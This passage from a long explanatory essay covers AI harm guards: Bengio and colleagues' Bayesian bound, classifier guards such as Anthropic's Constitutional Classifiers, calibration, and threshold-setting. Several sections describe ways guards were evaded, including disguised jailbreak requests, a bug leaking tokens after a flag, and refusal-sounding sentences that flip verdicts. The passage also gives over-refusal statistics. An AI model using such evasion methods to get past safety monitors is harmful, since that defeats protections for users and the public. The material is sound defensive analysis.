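The researchers compared four guards over 10,000 episodes. One averages over the theories, and two use the cautious rules from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. The fourth has access to the hidden list and therefore to the true probability of an explosion.

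With the cheating guard, the agent almost never died when θ was small enough, but it often died at θ = 0.1. This is unsurprising, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has about a 93% chance of dying. With the averaging guard, the agent never died at small values of θ, died often at larger ones, and generally earned less than with the cheating guard.

The results for the guard from Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on β. With β near 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at θ = 0.1 the agent died so early and often that its reward began to fall. With β near 0, the guard blocked almost everything, even at larger values of θ, so there were few deaths and little reward. With intermediate values of β, it performed much like the averaging guard, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guard from Proposition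 3.3, which assumes independent data, was about as strict as the one from Proposition 4.5 with a low β, although the game's data are not independent.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was above the true probability, using an agent that pulled arms at random, with no guard and no deaths. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least 1 − β / P(T). Since each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, this bound is about 90% for β = 0.0001, but for β = 0.001 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. For larger values of β, the measured rate was well above the guarantee.

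The overall rate of overestimation is misleading because most of the overestimates were for safer arms. For the most dangerous arms, which had a true explosion probability of 50%, a guard with a large β usually gave an estimate that was too low.

The game is also about as favorable to the theory as a test can be, because the correct theory of the world is always among the 1,024 candidates, the agent sees every reward, and a computer can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Even so, the results give little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging with a strict threshold.

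### If the correct theory is missing

The guarantees apply only if the correct theory is one of those the guard started with. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the guard's only two theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head favors the 70% theory and each tail favors the 30% theory by the same factor, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 for the 70% theory. Later, tails will be ten ahead, and the odds will be just as high for the 30% theory. The posterior keeps swinging forever, and the swings get larger. If only one of the theories predicts harm, even a guard with a very small cutoff will sometimes drop that theory.

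The coin is an extreme case because the two theories are equally wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior can instead concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict observations. But a theory can predict observations very well and still be wrong about harm. For example, a theory that describes every common side effect of a drug but omits a rare fatal one will fit nearly all the patient records.

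*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that LessWrong's automated screening rejected under its rule against AI-written text, argues that it is circular to assume the correct theory is in the set. Confirming this would require confirming that the guard models the world well enough in every detail that matters for harm. Anyone who could do that would have solved most of the problem that the guarantee was meant to address. The draft adds that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly, and regards the theorem as a good first step.

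In his blog post, Bengio responds to the worry that the correct theory may be missing by having the guard consider an enormous set of theories. A computer program can represent anything computable, so if the guard considers programs of any length, he is confident that they include a correct explanation, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues formally require the set to include at least one correct causal model. They justify this requirement on the grounds that people can express every known scientific model in ordinary language, mathematics and code.

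This is a good reply to the objection that the correct theory might be impossible to write down. It is a weaker reply to the objection of circularity, because a guard that can express a theory may still never consider it. Bengio regards this as the most serious of three errors a neural network can make when proposing theories. If the network includes a false theory, the guard may be too cautious. If it gets a theory's probability slightly wrong, more training can help. But if it misses a plausible theory, the guard can be confidently wrong about harm, and checking the network's own proposals won't reveal the gap. Bengio suggests adding a second, more exploratory search for theories and giving the system everything people have already proposed, including the scientific literature, so that the guard would miss only theories that humans had also missed.

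Another objection in the draft is that the proofs need a countable set of theories, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all programs is countable, but a set with one theory for every possible value of a continuous parameter, such as the exact dose at which a drug becomes dangerous, is not. Designers could round the parameter to ten decimal places, but then the set might contain only a close approximation of the correct theory, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

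The guard can be right about a draft without having the correct theory. The bound holds whenever at least one of the theories the guard uses predicts at least as much harm as the correct one. For example, a guard with no theory of chemistry can still withhold a recipe for poisonous gas if it has a crude theory that mixing cleaning products is dangerous. The bound probably holds for many familiar dangers. It is less likely to hold for new ones, because every available theory may underestimate the harm, and there is no theorem for identifying the drafts where this happens.

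### Theories that would forbid almost anything

A large set of theories includes some that are absurdly pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They note that even with unlimited data, some simple theories that fit all of it may predict harm from harmless actions.

The theory that pancake recipes are harmless until tomorrow and deadly from then on makes the same predictions about the past as the sensible theory that they are always harmless. Past data therefore can't change the ratio between the two theories' probabilities. If describing the exception takes ten extra bits, Bengio's length-based prior gives the odd theory about a thousandth of the sensible theory's probability. A thousandth is twenty times the cutoff of 0.00005, so the guard takes the odd theory into account and withholds the recipe. The problem can recur after tomorrow, because somebody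 can write the same theory with a later date.

Averaging reduces the influence of such theories but doesn't always remove it. If the odd theory has a posterior of 0.1% and predicts certain death, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the average risk. A guard with a plain limit of 5% would still release the recipe. But if the risk of death is otherwise 1 in a million, the odd theory raises the average about a thousandfold, which increases the log-odds by 6.9. A guard that withholds answers when the log-odds rise by more than 1 would therefore withhold the recipe.

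Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent. For a question-answering system, this might be a collection of expert answers with records of what happened to the people who received them. Such records would count against a theory that pancake recipes have always been deadly, but not against a theory that they become deadly tomorrow. Only a lower prior or a higher cutoff can exclude the second theory. A higher cutoff may void the guarantee, while a lower prior keeps it, provided the designers are right that the theory is absurd.

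### Too many theories to check

The bandit game has 1,024 theories because each of its ten features either yields a reward or doesn't. Thirty features would give more than a billion theories, and a hundred would give about 10³⁰. A theory of what happens after someone reads a medical answer would need many more features, and no computer could go through all the possible theories in time to answer the user. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

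One proposal is to do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to estimate the probabilities that an exact calculation would give. Each new question then needs only a quick pass through the network. Researchers call this amortized inference, because the computation used for training is spread over all later questions. Bengio finds it appealing that designers can improve the approximation with a larger network and longer training, without collecting more data.

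The cautious rule also needs a search for the worst plausible theory. Bengio suggests having the network assume that harm followed and propose theories that would explain it. He compares this to the way a frightening possibility comes to mind and makes a person hesitate. If a long search finds no plausible theory of harm, the guard can be more confident, though not certain, that none exists. A mathematical proof that no plausible theory puts the probability of harm above the limit would be better, and his collaborator David Dalrymple wants to explore that approach. Another idea in the 2024 paper is to work with partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. This could remove the need for one theory that is correct about everything.

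In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computing power. Before that limit, the researchers rely on safety margins. Suppose designers want to withhold any draft whose exact estimated probability of harm reaches 1%, and they know that the network's estimate is nearly always within 0.4 percentage points of the exact figure. They can set the threshold at 0.6%. When the uncertainty is large, the system should withhold the answer.

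The 0.4 is hard to know because measuring the network's error directly requires the exact figure, which designers can't compute. They could test the network on small problems like the bandit, where exact answers are available, but errors on small problems may be a poor guide to errors on large ones. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this uncertainty to future work. The error can also be small on nearly all questions but large on a few, and an answering model that has learned which drafts have harm the guard underestimates could make those few cases common. Bengio and colleagues also argue that approximation errors by themselves don't create an incentive for the Predictor to steer the world, which matters for their 2026 theorem but doesn't make any single estimate more accurate.

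### Questions with very unlikely premises

Some questions are about situations that almost never occur. A user might write, "Suppose a patient has taken both medicines every day for fifty years. Is one more dose safe?" Bayes' rule gives a definite answer as long as the premise has a probability above zero, and the 2026 paper requires nothing more. But that answer can depend on tiny probabilities that no data have tested.

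In the medicines example, suppose the premise has a probability of 1 in a billion under "no interaction" and "mild interaction", and 1 in a million under "severe interaction". Once the guard takes the premise as given, the posterior of "severe interaction" rises from 1% to 91%, because the premise is a thousand times more probable under that theory. If the harm estimates under each theory stay the same, the average harm estimate rises from 0.77% to about 46%. But if the premise's true probability under "severe interaction" is also 1 in a billion, the average should still be 0.77%. Whether the guard releases the draft then depends on whether it assigns the premise a probability of 1 in a million or 1 in a billion under "severe interaction", and nobody could check which is right.

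In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues avoid this shift by assuming that the context of a question is no evidence about which theory is correct. But if the premise is impossible under a theory, the probability of harm under that theory is still undefined, and designers have to decide whether to leave the theory out or choose a probability for it. Leaving it out might remove the only theory that predicts danger.

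Training does little to correct mistakes about unusual premises, because such premises are rare in the data and mistakes about them add little to the network's total error. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on the questions it receives, unjustified confidence becomes rarer as training continues. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare these questions to the experiments that overturned well-established scientific theories by testing new conditions.

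Withholding answers whenever the premise is too improbable would tend to block long, detailed questions, because very few people will ever be in exactly the situation described. A patient who lists six medicines, two allergies and a recent operation describes a combination that may never have occurred before, and this patient may need the answer more than most. The guard would have to distinguish unusual details that matter for harm from those that don't, which already requires a good theory of harm.

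## Scores from trained guard models, and whether they are probabilities of harm

Companies today use guard models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. A model's score measures how strongly a text resembles the forbidden kind. These models don't compare theories about what a patient or a poisoner will do next. Sorting text is much easier, and a computer can do it in the time a user is willing to wait.

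### How developers build a guard

Developers can start with written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a list of rules, called a constitution, that covers both permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules on permitted topics, the guard would refuse far too much harmless chemistry.

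A language model without safety training then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and disguising them in ways attackers are known to use. The developers also add ordinary questions and answers collected from contractors. If they change a rule, they can generate new examples and retrain the guard without waiting for real incidents.

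Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on this material. One reads the question before the answering model starts. The other reads the answer as the answering model writes it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the program stops the answer. By then the user has seen the beginning, so this classifier has to detect harm early.

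A linear probe needs much less computation than a separate guard model because it reuses the answering model's activations, the internal numbers that model produces as it works. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

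Some newer guards work out the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt and the most plausible harmful one, then compare them. They output a label instead of a probability for each reading. Writing out this reasoning is slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard trained to make the comparison internally, without writing sentences, which handled single prompts about 19 times faster. It can write an explanation afterwards on request, though the explanation may not match the process that produced the verdict.

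### Where the number comes from

Many guards are language models that reply with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how to turn these into a guard score. The program takes the logits u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", ignores all other tokens, and calculates

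score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

If u is 3.1 and s is 0.9, the score is 0.90. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2.2 here and equals the log-odds of the score.

Whether a score of 0.90 is an accurate probability that a text is unsafe depends partly on how common unsafe texts are. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard called LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe. It then converts the ratio into a score by assuming that the two labels are equally common. A text that is nine times as probable under "unsafe" therefore scores 0.9. But if only 1 in 1,000 texts sent to a chatbot is unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the same text a probability of 9 / (9 + 999), or about 0.9%. Lek and colleagues point out that developers often don't know the true proportion.

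### From a forbidden category to a harm

Suppose the score of 0.9 is correct, so that there really is a 90% chance that a draft belongs to a forbidden category. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 released answers of this kind leads to the harm event H, and that permitted answers never do. The probability of H is then

0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009,

or 9 in 100,000. A guard with a limit of 5% on the probability of H would release the draft. Anyone who read 0.9 as the probability of harm would be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

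This factor also varies by category. If 1 in 100 answers in another category leads to harm, a draft that scores 0.3 there has a 0.3% chance of causing harm, about 33 times the risk of the draft that scored 0.9. Separate thresholds for each category would help, but the risk also varies within categories. The weapons category, for example, may include both a draft that repeats an encyclopedia article and a draft that solves the one step an amateur is stuck on.

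If the first conversion is right, a company that withholds drafts at a score of 0.5 in effect refuses a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm. Usually nobody knows the conversion rate. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, researchers would have to release about 250,000 forbidden answers and find out what happened after each one, which nobody should do.

The 2026 LawZero definition also requires the probability of H if the system stays silent, which a classifier doesn't provide. If that probability is 6 in 100,000, releasing the draft raises the log-odds of H by about 0.4. If it is 1 in 100,000, the increase is about 2.2. A guard with a limit of 1 would release the draft in the first case and withhold it in the second, although the classifier's score is 0.9 in both.

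What "unsafe" means for a guard model depends on whose examples the developers used. Islam and colleagues trained the same design on three collections of labeled prompts and tested each version on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. The version trained on ToxicChat's examples scored 83.7 out of 100, while the others scored 70.4 and 69.3. Some of this gap may come from differences in style, and some from disagreement about what "unsafe" means.

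Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a score for harmful intent also predicts whether the model will give a harmful answer. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and made a plain and a disguised version of each. Their guard scored each request from the answering model's internal signals before the model wrote anything. With plain requests, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93.6% of the time. With disguised requests, this figure fell to 80.3%, while the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from Llama, the study's main model, rose from 5% to 27%.

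The score was worse than guessing at predicting which disguised harmful requests would succeed. A successful request scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time, whereas random scores would give 50%. At a threshold that blocked about 6% of harmless requests, the guard blocked 31 of the 73 disguised requests that failed but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. Most of the disguised requests it blocked would therefore have failed anyway, but it still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23.

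The internal signals did contain the missing information. When Luo and colleagues trained a predictor on the same signals to predict success instead, it ranked a successful request above a failed one 93% of the time, and 72.5% of the time on another collection of attacks. This suggests that developers could improve guards by training them on outcomes. However, "success" means that another guard classified the answering model's text as harmful. The studies had no real users, so none could track what people did with the answers.

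### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues reported the first large test of this approach in January 2025. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and estimate that 183 actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one and set ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

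None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the most successful attacker's reports together contained six answers. One report seemed at first to succeed completely, because a bug in the surrounding program meant it could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

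The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for ordinary use. An improved version, with rules for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the answering model alone.

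These figures describe different systems, so the best of them can't be combined. Human attackers tested the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the version that refused very little was tested only with automated attacks. The improved method, applied to the broader rules from the human test, had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%, more than four times the usually quoted 0.38-point increase.

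The paper comes closest to estimating a probability of harm in a rough model of a scientific process with many steps, which Sharma and colleagues call illustrative. The model assumes a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful attacker, and only partial information otherwise. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence probably makes this figure too low, since a method that works on one question may well work on the next.

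### The cascade that replaced them

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that judges answers together with the questions that prompted them. A linear probe watches every exchange. If its score is high enough, the program calls a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and combines the two results:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe log-odds + 0.45 × classifier log-odds.

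If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only leads to a second check. The combination also works better than two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, scoring live conversations without blocking them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Since that 0.05% includes any correct refusals, needless refusals can't make up more than 0.05% of traffic overall. They could still be much more common among chemists, and Sharma and colleagues had already found a more noticeable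 increase in refusals for chemistry questions with the older system.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. They measure robustness by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Guard's computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
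|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The evidence on robustness is encouraging but less precise than the reported rates suggest. With a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's rate. The rewards and target questions also changed during the research. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated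 tools.

The new architecture probably accounts for little of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

None of this requires the scores to be probabilities. The researchers set a classifier's threshold at the value where it refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. If they doubled every log-odds value and the threshold, the system would make the same decisions.

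The probe's training deliberately moves its score away from an accurate forecast. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one then turns to forbidden material. After that paragraph, the correct probability that the complete answer will be harmful is 50%, and ordinary training would push the probe toward this figure. Cunningham and colleagues change the training so that the probe can give the harmless paragraph a low score without penalty. This is sensible for a guard that can stop the answer later, but the score now describes only the text so far, and a designer who wants the probability that the rest will be harmful needs another way to estimate it.

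### How well confidence matches accuracy

Before using a score as a probability, designers need to know whether it is calibrated for the category it predicts. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group a guard's verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 200 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points.

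In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured this error for nine guards on 12 sets of labeled examples. The lowest average error was 14.4% for questions and 11.4% for answers. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence but were right much less often than that. The error also depended on which model wrote the answers. For Llama Guard, an early guard from Meta, it was 10.5% on answers from one model and 49.4% on answers from another.

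A guard model can classify texts accurately even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak attempts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Lek and colleagues found the same pattern in newer guards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was best on average at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, yet its calibration error was 13.84%, compared with 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard. Even LLaDA-Guard's probabilities were off by almost nine percentage points on average, which is a large error for anyone trying to enforce a 5% limit.

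Developers can correct the scores with temperature scaling, a simple method that divides every log-odds value by a constant chosen using labeled examples. With a constant of 2, log-odds of 2.2 become 1.1, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The method doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help a guard that ranks harmful texts below harmless ones.

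It also does little for a guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. The same paper tested a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at one end or the other, so moving its threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would change almost nothing. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless cases, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

A well-calibrated guard can also be poor at separating harmful drafts from harmless ones, as the thousand drafts that all scored 3% showed. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) measures calibration and separation independently, for scores that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The method that best separated correct from incorrect answers was less well calibrated than several others. Developers who plan to recalibrate anyway might reasonably prefer it.

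Recalibration works only if the examples used for it resemble the cases the guard will be used on. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) shows this for models that judge images and text. The researchers recalibrated the scores and chose thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless cases. The thresholds flagged 5% to 6% of harmless cases in new data from the same collection, but 17% to 20% in a different collection. A system that used the same thresholds on the second collection would needlessly refuse more than three times as often as intended.

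### Scores that follow the wording

Rewording a text without changing its meaning shouldn't affect the probability of harm. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores vary between paraphrases, and that smaller guards are less consistent. Training a guard to give paraphrases similar scores also improved its calibration.

Refusal wording causes a more serious inconsistency. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) took harmful answers and added a sentence that sounded like a refusal, leaving the harmful content in place. They tested nine guards and report, for five of them, how often the added sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. Averaged over three wordings, the rate ranged from 3.07% of all harmful answers for the largest version of Qwen3Guard tested to 26.45% for WildGuard. WildGuard had caught only about 67% of these answers before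 the sentence was added, so the addition made it miss about two fifths of the answers it had caught.

The training examples seem to be the cause. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard that learned to treat refusals as harmless could be well calibrated on those examples, but this rule fails when a text contains both a refusal and a harmful answer. When Feng and colleagues added unrelated or neutral sentences instead of refusals, WildGuard's verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the answers. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were also much less sensitive to refusal wording.

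Feng and colleagues partly fixed this mistake without retraining by finding and suppressing a small number of internal components linked to it. Averaged across seven guards, the share of harmful answers that got past the guard with at least one of the three wordings fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The guards still recognized real refusals about as well as before.

Wording can also lead a guard to score a harmless prompt as harmful. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time and found that a phrase such as "credit card details" could immediately raise the score from low to near certainty. They also tested guards on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The share of these prompts that guards accepted ranged from 28% for the smaller of two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian to 98% for the largest version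 of Google's ShieldGemma.

A high score on an over-refusal test isn't enough, because a guard that accepts everything would get 100% on PHTest. When Lek and colleagues used the standard threshold of 0.5, the same version of ShieldGemma had an average F1 of only about 36 on collections that mix safe and unsafe texts. Llama Guard 3 accepted slightly fewer PHTest prompts, 95%, but its average F1 was 78. LLaDA-Guard accepted 88% and had an average F1 of 85.

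### Checking the guard with another model

Privacy agreements often prevent companies from reading real conversations to see where their guard goes wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), researchers at Microsoft, tested whether a second model could estimate the probability that each of the guard's decisions is correct. They used three guards and 13 datasets covering harmful requests and attempts to plant instructions or extract information.

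The guards themselves did poorly, with accuracy between 58% and 69% averaged over the collections. They missed 46% to 59% of the cases they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones. These averages cover very different kinds of attack, so they don't show the miss rate for weapons questions or any other single danger.

The second model's scores were useful for ranking decisions. A company could accept the highest-scoring 37.5% to 52% of decisions, depending on the guard, with errors in at most 15% of them, and send the rest to a slower, stronger evaluator. But the scores were poor as probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues always tested the second model on a collection it hadn't seen in training, and even the best pairing of guard and second model had an average calibration error of 0.206. The most accurate second models, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, returned only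 a verdict, without a probability.

Faulkner and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scores as estimates of how accurate a guard is in real use. They recommend choosing a cutoff from the error rates that researchers measure at each score. For example, if 35% of decisions with a score of 0.8 were wrong in testing, a company could still use the score safely, as long as nobody mistook it for an 80% chance of being right.

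## Choosing the threshold

Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing a cutoff from measured error rates, but a company can't use error rates alone to decide how many needless refusals to accept in order to stop one more harmful answer. It also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, studied this problem in 1957 and again in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). His machine could either name a character or reject it. Chow assigned a loss, a number for how bad the outcome is, to a misreading, a rejection and a correct reading. He proved that the average loss is lowest if the machine rejects a character whenever the probability of misreading it is above a fixed value, which the three losses determine.

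### The cost rule

Suppose that a harmless answer is worth B, that a harmful one does damage L, and that withholding an answer has no value or cost. If a draft is harmful with probability p, releasing it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is better than withholding it when

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold θ. If one harmful answer does as much damage as 10,000 harmless answers do good, θ is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Designers who set θ at 5%, as in the cleaning-products example, treat a poisoning as only 19 times as bad as a harmless answer is good.

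L has to be the average harm from the event whose probability is p. Suppose p is a calibrated probability that a draft belongs to a forbidden category, 1 in 10,000 forbidden answers leads to a poisoning, and the harm from a poisoning is 100 million times B. The average harm from a forbidden answer is then 10,000 times B, so the correct threshold for the category score is 0.0001. If the designers set L to the harm from a poisoning, their threshold would be 10,000 times too low.

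If withholding has a cost of its own, W, the rule becomes

p < (B + W) / (B + L).

With L still at 10,000 B, a W of 99 B raises θ from 0.01% to 1%. If W is as large as L, θ reaches 100% and the guard should release every answer. The parent asking about the injector is close to this case, because the child could die if the guard refuses. Using a single W for all users is crude, since the same refusal barely affects someone who is just curious.

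The rule also changes when the harm could happen without the answer. If the answer is worth B in either case, the guard should compare p₁ and p₀, the probabilities of harm with and without the answer, and release it when

p₁ − p₀ < B / L.

This limits the difference between two probabilities, while Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper limits the difference between their log-odds. A limit of 1 on the log-odds lets a risk of 1 in a million rise by about 1.7 in a million, and a risk of 10% rise by about 13 percentage points. The cost rule would give the first of these limits only if the harm were about 580,000 times as bad as the answer is good, and the second only if it were under 8 times as bad. Designers may still want a log-odds limit, for example to interrupt a long chain of steps early, but they can't derive it from the harm and benefit of a single answer.

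### When harmful questions are rare

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000,000 questions, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful ones and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the rest. This gives 95 correct flags and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so only about 9% of the flags are right.

The same guard would look far better in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, where 99.9% of its flags would be right. Its flags are less reliable in real use because harmless questions are so common that even a tiny error rate produces more mistaken flags than there are harmful questions.

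Withholding can still be correct when most of the withheld answers are harmless. If the loss L from a harmful answer is 10,000 times the benefit B of a harmless one, withholding 95 harmful answers prevents a loss of 950,000 B, while withholding 1,000 harmless ones gives up 1,000 B. About 9% of these withheld answers are harmful, which is nearly 900 times the threshold of 0.0001. The guard would be worth using even if a harmful answer were only 11 times as bad as a harmless one is good.

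These totals combine all the flagged questions, so they don't show whether the threshold is in the right place. To judge that, designers should look at the extra questions that a stricter setting would flag. The figures below are made up.

| Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions caught | Needless refusals | Extra needless refusals for each extra harmful question caught |
|---|---|---|---|
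| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | – |
| 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 99 | 50,000 | 40,000 |

If a harmful answer does 10,000 B of harm, going from 0.1% to 1% is worthwhile, because it adds 3,000 needless refusals for each additional harmful answer stopped. Going from 1% to 5% is not worthwhile. But even at 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers is harmful, so the policy is hard to defend to the people whose questions are refused.

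### Allowing for errors in the estimate

Bengio and colleagues subtract a safety margin from the limit to allow for errors in the guard's estimate. For example, a margin of 0.4 percentage points lowers a limit of 1% to a threshold of 0.6%. With a limit of 0.01%, the same margin would be 40 times the limit, so the threshold would fall below zero and the guard would have to withhold every answer.

For rare harms, it makes more sense to express the error in the guard's estimates as a factor. If the estimates may be up to ten times too low, designers can divide the threshold θ by ten, for example from 0.0001 to 0.00001. This lowers the threshold by about 2.3 on the log-odds scale.

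The threshold θ needs no safety margin for uncertainty that the guard's estimate already includes. Suppose the guard assigns equal probability to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, and the cost rule already uses that average, so lowering θ as well would count the same uncertainty twice. The margin should cover errors that the guard's probabilities leave out, such as a missing theory of harm or a poor approximation by the neural network.

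Statisticians can also set a threshold without trusting the scores. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a general method, which a company could use as follows. It collects n past cases, each with a guard score and a correct label. For any possible θ, it counts the missed harms, meaning the harmful answers that the guard would have released. It then picks the highest θ for which

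(missed harms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the rate of missed harms that the company accepts. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a missed harm. The probability of a missed harm on the next case is then at most ε. This is true however badly calibrated the scores are, which is why statisticians call the method distribution-free. A guard with poor scores simply ends up with a lower θ and more needless refusals.

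If the company uses only harmful cases to choose θ, ε limits the share of harmful answers that get through. With 100 such cases and ε at 5%, it can accept a θ that misses at most four of them, since (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 5%.

The method assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and could equally well have appeared anywhere among them. Attackers break this assumption when they change their questions in response to refusals. Ordinary changes in use can break it too. For example, thresholds tuned on one collection flagged far too many harmless cases in another. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so a guard that misses 5% of harmful answers overall could miss nearly all of those in one language.

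Very rare harms leave too few past cases to set a threshold this way. Even if the guard has missed nothing so far, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be no more than ε. A limit of one missed harm per million answers therefore requires at least 999,999 past answers, and the company has to know what each of them led to. Limiting misses to 0.1% of harmful answers requires at least 999 harmful answers, and nobody has records of that many mass poisonings that began with a chatbot. Developers can write artificial attacks instead, but then the old cases and the new ones no longer come from the same source.

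### Acceptable risk in other industries, and who should decide

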